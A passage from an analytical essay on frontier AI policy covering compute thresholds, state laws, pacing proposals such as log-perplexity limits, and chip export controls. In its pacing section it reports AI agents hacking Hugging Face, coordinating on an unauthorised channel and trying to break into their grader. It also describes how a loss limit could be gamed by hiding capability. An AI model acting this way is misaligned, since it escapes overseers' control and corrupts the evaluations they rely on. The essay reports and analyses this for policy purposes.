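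Anthropic also says it supports the RAISE Act, although its co-founder Jack Clark worried in June 2025 that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI came to support all of these laws. In July 2026, just after Illinois passed a similar law with independent audits, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for building a common baseline. Lehane listed published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits as the baseline's core elements and did not discuss where the threshold should be.

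Developers' support for compute thresholds has some value, but it required little of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law. The 10^26 FLOP threshold remained from the executive order through SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while the duties attached to it shrank from shutdown controls and a conditional prohibition on release to publishing documents and reporting incidents.

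The companies now disagree about what should happen to the state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to build on them with a single federal law that preempts the states' rules on the same risks. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

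### Other ways to draw the line

Newsom (2024) made the most prominent attack on the threshold itself in his veto message. He argued that a law based on cost and computation could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model doing basic tasks. He preferred rules that considered whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

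Rules about use make sense for a hiring tool but work less well for the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed, because someone who steals a general-purpose model won't use it in the setting its developer declared. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This suggests that he had objected to the duties SB 1047 imposed at least as much as to its threshold.

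A law could instead define its scope by capability, as OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint does for independent assessments. King & Spalding report that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which would give the federal government access to frontier models for security testing, also defines those models by capability. Neither proposal would let officials block a release. An early version of SB 1047 included a crude capability test, which covered models that "perform similarly" to one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of business groups it led, objected that the bill did not make clear which models this meant (CalChamber 2024).

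That complaint shows why lawmakers keep returning to FLOP, which a developer can at least calculate in advance. OpenAI's blueprint is similarly unclear. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who reviewed it provision by provision, points out that OpenAI promises to spare start-ups but does not specify the threshold or who pays for compliance. Until Congress decides both, she argues, nobody can tell whether the framework protects small companies or entrenches big ones. Loss of control and recursive self-improvement, two of the main risks the blueprint covers, also have no agreed measurements yet.

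A cost threshold is easier to state but goes out of date. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objected that one company could cross a dollar threshold and face regulation indefinitely, while a competitor trained a similar model six months later for less money and avoided regulation. The objection is sound for a test based on cost alone. SB 1047 made the problem worse by requiring a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could avoid regulation by staying under either.

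Other proposals set thresholds for companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year, because much of the risk comes from how a company works and not from any single model. Revenue, which California and New York chose, is simpler to verify, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the largest model in the world and still face only the lighter duties. A test based on research spending would cover such a laboratory.

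Google has put more thought into who should regulate AI than into where to draw the line between frontier models and less capable systems. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed the company's July 2026 proposal for an industry-based body, overseen by a federal agency, to govern frontier models (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Existing laws would cover less capable systems already in wide use. The proposal still needs some way to distinguish those systems from frontier models.

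### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was not clear exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. By 2026 he thought the risks had arrived, and he cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of how seriously frontier models could threaten cybersecurity. He wanted rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and can ground them.

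Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If they found unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter the model's deployment, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to secure their model weights, regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, work with the government against major attackers, and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

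The essay gives no number for the threshold, but the accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) does. It covers developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The example model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be covered if Google trained it, but not if a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million did.

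The compute figure is a tenth of the one Anthropic accepted in 2024. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later because the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Two years earlier, it had asked only for a power to raise the compute figure.

On blocking releases, the framework is more tentative than the essay. It offers lawmakers a range of options and invites them to start with a lighter version. In the main one, an agency could act if:

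- a developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go through the courts, and could also forbid it to act on its own judgement of the risk. That would make the evaluator's findings very important, because the agency could not act on its doubts about a model if the paperwork was in order and the evaluator was satisfied.

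Even so, this goes well beyond the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law or proposal requires a covered developer's safety practices to be adequate. Anthropic's last ground for action comes close to such a requirement, because a developer could fully follow its own safety plan and still lose permission to deploy.

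Compute only sets the scope of the proposal. If we apply the removal test by deleting the 10^25 figure and having Congress name the companies it wants to cover, the outside tests and the power to block a release would still work as before. Ryan (2026) reads the proposal the same way in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. He mentions the threshold in passing as the line above which testing begins, and treats the government's power to stop a deployment as the real departure from the industry's earlier position.

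The compute threshold leaves out a company that earns a lot from AI products but trains only small models, and developers can use it to determine in advance whether they need to arrange an evaluation. But it provides no protection if the tests miss a dangerous ability, because a developer that passes them can train a model of any size. The June remedies also apply only to deploying models, not to training them. The draft bill that Anthropic later sent to Congress would let the Commerce Department halt training as well.

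Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, perhaps fairly soon, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. He did not say whether those would include a limit on compute.

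## Limits on AI progress that are not measured in compute

No law that uses a compute threshold slows AI developers down. In 2026 several frontier developers began to propose limits on their own progress, mostly not measured in compute. OpenAI wants to measure the limits by a model's error in predicting text. Anthropic has put more weight on outside evaluators and on agreements between companies. Both describe their aim as pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

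### Why developers began to talk about slowing down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a short joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories, who soon numbered 1,171, warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

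The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. It is notable mainly for its signatories, who include Amodei, Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

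In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

The second was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents coordinated the hack over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to break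 into the program that graded their work.

The attack did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this, but the worry explains why he wants to slow the growth of capability itself. He thinks the agents' intentions were already bad enough to do serious harm, and that only their limited ability kept the damage small.

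He did not want the pause that others proposed in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from more time with them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

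### Log-perplexity

A limit on progress needs a unit of measurement. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn those probabilities into a score. We look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results:

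log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave the correct first token, p₂ the correct second token, and so on. If a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is their average, about 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss when they measure it on a model that has finished pre-training but not post-training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

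OpenAI measured the loss on text that it had held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, and the last two columns here follow from them:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
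| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

(The typical probability is a geometric mean.) These small differences compound over a passage. Over 100 tokens, the gap of 0.08 per token between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 adds up to 8, so GPT-4 assigns the correct passage about 3,000 (e⁸) times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

Pachocki thinks that most of what modern AI can do comes from prediction, and that other methods mostly harness the intelligence it produces. He therefore expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current alignment checks to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when they are being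 tested or trained.

He proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on a second limit and milestone. Each limit is closer to a cap than to a threshold that triggers duties, but developers could raise the cap once they reached the milestone.

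### Why loss may be a better gauge than FLOP

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

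Researchers did not expect an acceleration. The usual scaling law, an empirical rule relating loss to compute, has roughly this form:

loss = floor + a ÷ (training compute)ᵇ

The floor is the loss from the part of the text that nobody could predict, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If a developer multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each yearly improvement is smaller than the last. Cotra and colleagues point out that standard scaling laws would therefore suggest a slowdown. If the acceleration is real, either OpenAI's training compute jumped or its methods got much better.

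A FLOP count measures increases in compute but misses gains from better methods and data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and better model designs as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, matching a 2025 run with the methods and data of 2019 would have taken about 44 times as much compute. Their runs were tiny by frontier standards, and they scored the models on fairly easy tests, so the exact factors may not apply to large models.

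Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator called Tenobrus on using perplexity to pace AI progress. Tenobrus isn't sure it is the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

It is still unclear how much of OpenAI's improvement came from efficiency. Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would answer the question. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an unexciting explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power it had previously been unable to use well. If so, the steep fall is partly a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's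 shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of held-out text is small.

These disputes matter a lot for predicting what happens in 2027 but less for choosing the unit of a limit, because a limit on loss applies whether a developer reached that loss with more chips or with better data. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit does not have to come down every time methods improve.

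Loss also has a practical advantage over capability tests because developers watch it throughout a training run and could stop the run at the limit, whereas many tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model. But a loss figure doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when he saw OpenAI's chart, so there is no obvious reason to set the first limit at 0.70 instead of 0.73.

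### Comparing two laboratories

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, which makes their published losses hard to compare. Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Lab B's model is slightly worse at predicting the text, but it looks much better per token because Lab B splits the text into smaller tokens, which are easier to predict. The total is a fairer measure because adding the tokens' log probabilities gives the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the whole passage, which doesn't depend on how the text is split.

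A common limit of 0.70 on loss per token would stop lab B, which has the weaker model, because it has already crossed that limit. Lab A could keep improving its model until its loss fell to 0.175 per byte.

Davidmanheim pointed out on the day of Pachocki's proposal that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing by bytes does solve this part of the problem, but OpenAI published its figures and a range per token, and Davidmanheim thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why its rule needs adjusting. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own chart, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't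 correct for this.

Choosing the test text is another difficulty. OpenAI used its own codebase, but its models may have learned its programmers' habits from related code. A fair limit would need to be measured on text that no developer had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could make such a dataset fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

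### Progress after pre-training

Pre-training loss does not measure gains from post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-4's loss, it would have allowed most of the progress of the next three years.

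Progress on the broader capability measures also didn't speed up in 2026 when improvement in loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens when working on a problem. If so, a model could predict text much better than its predecessor but improve less on tests that allow long reasoning. METR presents this as a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

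Even as a measure of prediction, loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model's confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy, perplexity will favour the less accurate model. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9 percent has an average loss of 0.69, because each confident mistake adds so much to the total. A second model that is right only 80 percent of the time, and gives its choice a probability of 80 percent, has a loss of 0.50, so a limit on loss would stop it before the more accurate model.

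Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and published the company's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica describes two of them. Laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

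The first of these drawbacks is the more worrying. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and a badly designed reward can encourage behaviour like the Hugging Face agents' attempt to hack their grader. A limit that pushed developers to use more reinforcement learning could make models less safe at the same level of ability.

### Gaming and overhang

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which, for at least a few months, developers train no model with a lower loss than today's models. They support it, but think other ways of pacing AI progress would work better.

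Their first objection is that developers can game the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable. If it gave Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, so it could never break the limit. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but a less obvious version might work. Suppose a developer trained its model to assign a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1 percent of the test text. The loss on each appearance would be 13.8, so a true overall loss of 0.70 would look like 0.83. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the developer could probably undo it with a little further training.

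Developers usually want high test scores, so evaluators watch for models that saw the answers in training. A loss limit reverses the incentive, because a developer near the limit wants its model to look worse. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They admit that auditors may not always be able to say what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train on a task other than predicting the next token, which would make its loss a less reliable measure of the model's ability.

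The second objection concerns overhang, the unused chips or methods that build up under a limit and allow a sudden jump when someone lifts or breaks it. Suppose developers froze loss at 0.76 for a year while researchers kept finding better methods at the pace of 2026. In the simplest case, they would end the year knowing how to train a model with a loss of about 0.60. A company that then broke the limit could make the whole jump in one training run of a few months, leaving safety researchers no intermediate models to learn from. Competitors who had never accepted the limit could also get the methods through leaks or theft.

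A limit on loss doesn't cover research at all, which brings compute back into the argument. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that it is crucial to limit AI research and not just the models that come out of it, and that his favourite way to pace AI is a compute cap. The case for this is fairly strong, because researchers need chips to test new methods, so a cap on a company's total compute would slow research as well as the training of big models. Davidmanheim answered that loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives, but he agreed that limiting pre-training alone is not enough. He would start by stopping all training until developers agree on rules.

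Compute limits also create an overhang. Larsen and colleagues note that if companies slowed down by moving chips from capability research to other work, they could later move the chips back, and progress would spike. Delaying the release of finished models also lets capability build up. Larsen and colleagues treat overhang as a drawback of nearly every way of slowing AI, and they would prefer to add a limit on progress in training algorithms to Pachocki's plan.

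Their third objection is that a developer could plausibly turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. That system could most likely build still smarter ones despite a limit on loss.

They support the proposal anyway. Overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and some limits may stay in place or be lifted gradually. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. The limit is incomplete because it leaves out post-training, which is a reason to add to it later. The limit could still do harm if it crowded out better measures, but they think a first real standard for pacing would more likely make later ones easier.

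This defence is reasonable as long as the limit is a first step. If developers treated it as sufficient, they would slow the part of AI development that barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but not the other part.

### What OpenAI's leaders left open

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman adopted the idea as company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI, but with evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also argued that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in *People must remain in control of the future*.

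*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". The first limits would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The paper also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control, and that it had already paused some training in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage.

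The essay gives no number for the first limit. As Constantin points out, it also doesn't specify who would check that laboratories follow the rules or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh but accurate at present, since no developer has to do anything differently because of the essay. It is less fair to the design, because a limit of 0.70, measured per byte on a shared dataset and tied to a named monitoring method, would be a much more definite commitment than the undefined yearly limit on capability that OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023.

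The lack of anyone to check is the hardest gap to fill. Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute from its chips and electricity use, but they can't estimate a model's loss without access to the model. OpenAI chose a better measure of progress than compute, but gave up one that outsiders could at least partly verify.

### Amodei's plan

The first step in Amodei's September essay is verification. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step whatever other companies did, and Anthropic has since begun working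 with such evaluators.

The second step is coordination among democracies, whose companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

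Compute plays a part in the third step proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which is for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls on chips are meant to preserve a lead over China, so that American companies could slow down without losing it. They are not used to measure or enforce the slowdown in the United States.

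The second essay, from November, outlines a possible American law based on five principles:

- a duty on companies to assess the risks of their models
- tests and audits
- outside evaluators working inside each company
- a limit on speed, so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete
- a deliberate pace for frontier AI in general

The first two continue Anthropic's June proposal for outside tests of models above 10^25 FLOP. The third would make Anthropic's voluntary commitment mandatory for everyone. The last two depart most from the June proposal because they concern how fast a company may advance, while that proposal mostly concerned whether a company could release a model it had already trained.

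Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period. Anthropic has set itself one of 14 days, along with a delay to its pre-training. A waiting period is a limit measured in days, so nobody has to agree on a dataset or count operations. Someone inside the company does need to be able to tell when the period began, which is another job for embedded evaluators. Like a limit on loss, a waiting period allows overhang if research continues during the wait.

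A speed limit on recursive self-improvement needs a measure other than days or loss. Lorica plans to watch what share of model development AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. He thinks both deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. AI's share of development is closer to what worries Amodei than loss is, but it is harder to define, because a company whose AI writes nearly all of its code may still have people choosing every experiment.

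Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the benefits are large. He believes developers can build powerful AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His plan therefore depends on alignment researchers making good use of the time that pacing provides.

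### The White House Accord

The US government has taken up one part of this, outside checks. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The Accord covers less than its name suggests, since "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei writes that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety, and thinks that discussing perplexity could further its goals.

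Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors with enough access could measure a model's loss on a common dataset, look for the tricks that Larsen and colleagues describe, and confirm that a company had observed a waiting period. The companies or the government would still have to choose a limit for the auditors to check.

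## Export controls that deny compute to rival countries

Export controls slow other companies, unlike a limit on loss or a waiting period, which slows the company that accepts it. When American developers ask their government to restrict chips, they nearly always mean chips for Chinese companies. Such controls deny compute to a rival without requiring restraint from the developer, which would mean training less, or more slowly, than its own chips allow.

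Governments could use export controls to restrain domestic AI developers as well as rival countries. In 2023 Suleyman suggested that Nvidia sell only to buyers who accept safety commitments, which would have restrained American buyers too. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models for about three weeks. But developers' advice on export controls contains almost no proposals to restrain American companies. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) urged the White House both to tighten chip controls and to add 50 gigawatts of power for the American AI industry by 2027. It expected that training one frontier model would by then take about five gigawatts, roughly 200 times what the earlier example cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws. That October OpenAI (2025) called electricity "a strategic asset" and also wanted much more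 of it.

One commenter on a LessWrong copy of Anthropic's advice wished the company had admitted that AI could go wrong without a malicious user, and had proposed the equivalent of seatbelts and maybe a speed limit. The complaint was fair at the time, because Anthropic had asked for government tests, better security and fewer chips for China, but not for any limit on what American companies build. Amodei's proposals for pacing came a year and a half later.

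### The Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced its broadest chip control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually shortened to the Diffusion Rule. The rule would require a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.) It would also require a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

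The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries faced some limits, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls, according to Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025) counts fewer than 20 countries in the top tier.

Most of the argument was about the middle tier. To stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through third countries, the rule capped how many chips each middle-tier country could import. Small orders, up to just under 1,700 H100s (worth about $40 million), needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

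At 50 percent utilisation, 1,700 H100s would need about four and a half months to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run, the European Union's threshold, and nearly four years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. A single exempt order was therefore little use for frontier training. But a smuggler who combined twelve such orders would have a cluster slightly larger than the one in the earlier example, which can finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about four months.

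BIS never enforced the rule's new requirements. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and that was still its position a year later, as Greenberg Traurig notes. The companies' comments on the rule are still useful because the companies had to take positions on specific numbers.

### What five companies wanted

Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed the whole rule. It argued in January 2025 that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would restrict technology already present in gaming computers.

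Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) supports the export rule's security standards for foreign data centres, which make it harder to divert chips to China, but calls for an end to the caps on middle-tier countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. Microsoft warned that customers in these countries would worry about future supply and turn to Chinese companies, which would help China's AI industry.

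Google was vaguer in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). It accepted the rule's security goals but complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It asked for "balanced" controls, quicker licensing and more resources for BIS, including AI tools for catching smugglers.

OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers but moving many more countries into the top one. Under the proposal in Lehane (2025), a country could qualify by committing to democratic principles in its use of AI and posing a low risk of leaking chips. The middle tier would contain only countries with a record of letting controlled chips through, and the government would abolish the national caps on compute. China and its allies would stay under strict controls, possibly extended to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. Lehane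 also wanted a coordinated ban on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Much of his advice concerned market share. He wanted the government to identify which countries would prefer to build on American AI and win over as many of them as possible.

Anthropic alone wanted the rule to be stricter. Amodei had been lukewarm about it in February 2025, when he called it of "less immediate concern", a remark recorded by Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. By April, in Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company considered it essential. It repeated three requests from its March advice:

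- Lower the licence-free limit of 1,700 H100s. Anthropic gave no new figure and left it to the government committee that reviews export licences.
- Require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before they host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
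- Give BIS more money for enforcement.

If the 50,000 chips were H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under seven weeks, so this request concerned installations that could train frontier models.

Anthropic supported its case with examples of smuggling. One smuggler hid processors in a false pregnancy belly, others packed GPUs with live lobsters, and Singapore was prosecuting a $390 million server fraud case. Anthropic also opposed any pause while officials revised the rule, because Chinese buyers stockpile before a deadline. They had ordered $16 billion worth of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shortly before the US government restricted it that April. Anthropic had asked for that restriction in March.

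These positions match the companies' business interests fairly well. Microsoft and Google rent out data centres around the world, and OpenAI wanted foreign customers. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with foreign buyers for scarce ones, so a stricter rule would have hurt it less than the others and might have made chips easier for it to get. This self-interest doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, but it is a reason to examine the argument separately from the company's willingness to make it.

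### The controls since December 2025

Anthropic has since become more insistent on export controls. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He praised the Trump administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China and urged it not to allow sales of the slightly weaker H200.

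Six weeks later the government did the opposite. From 15 January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie. Among other conditions, the BIS rule required an outside laboratory to test each shipment and applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries.

Chhabra asked for voluntary standards for trusted AI, to be shared with allies, and for tighter controls on chipmaking machines and on remote access to chips and models. He considered the machines the more durable source of leverage, because a country can stockpile or smuggle chips but needs a full set of machines to keep producing them. American controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them through rental. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance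 were training their best models on American chips in South-East Asia.

A new rule addressed this gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop remote computing from undermining the existing restrictions on shipments. The requirements for those five countries exclude most buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American developer can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while its Chinese competitor loses access to compute there.

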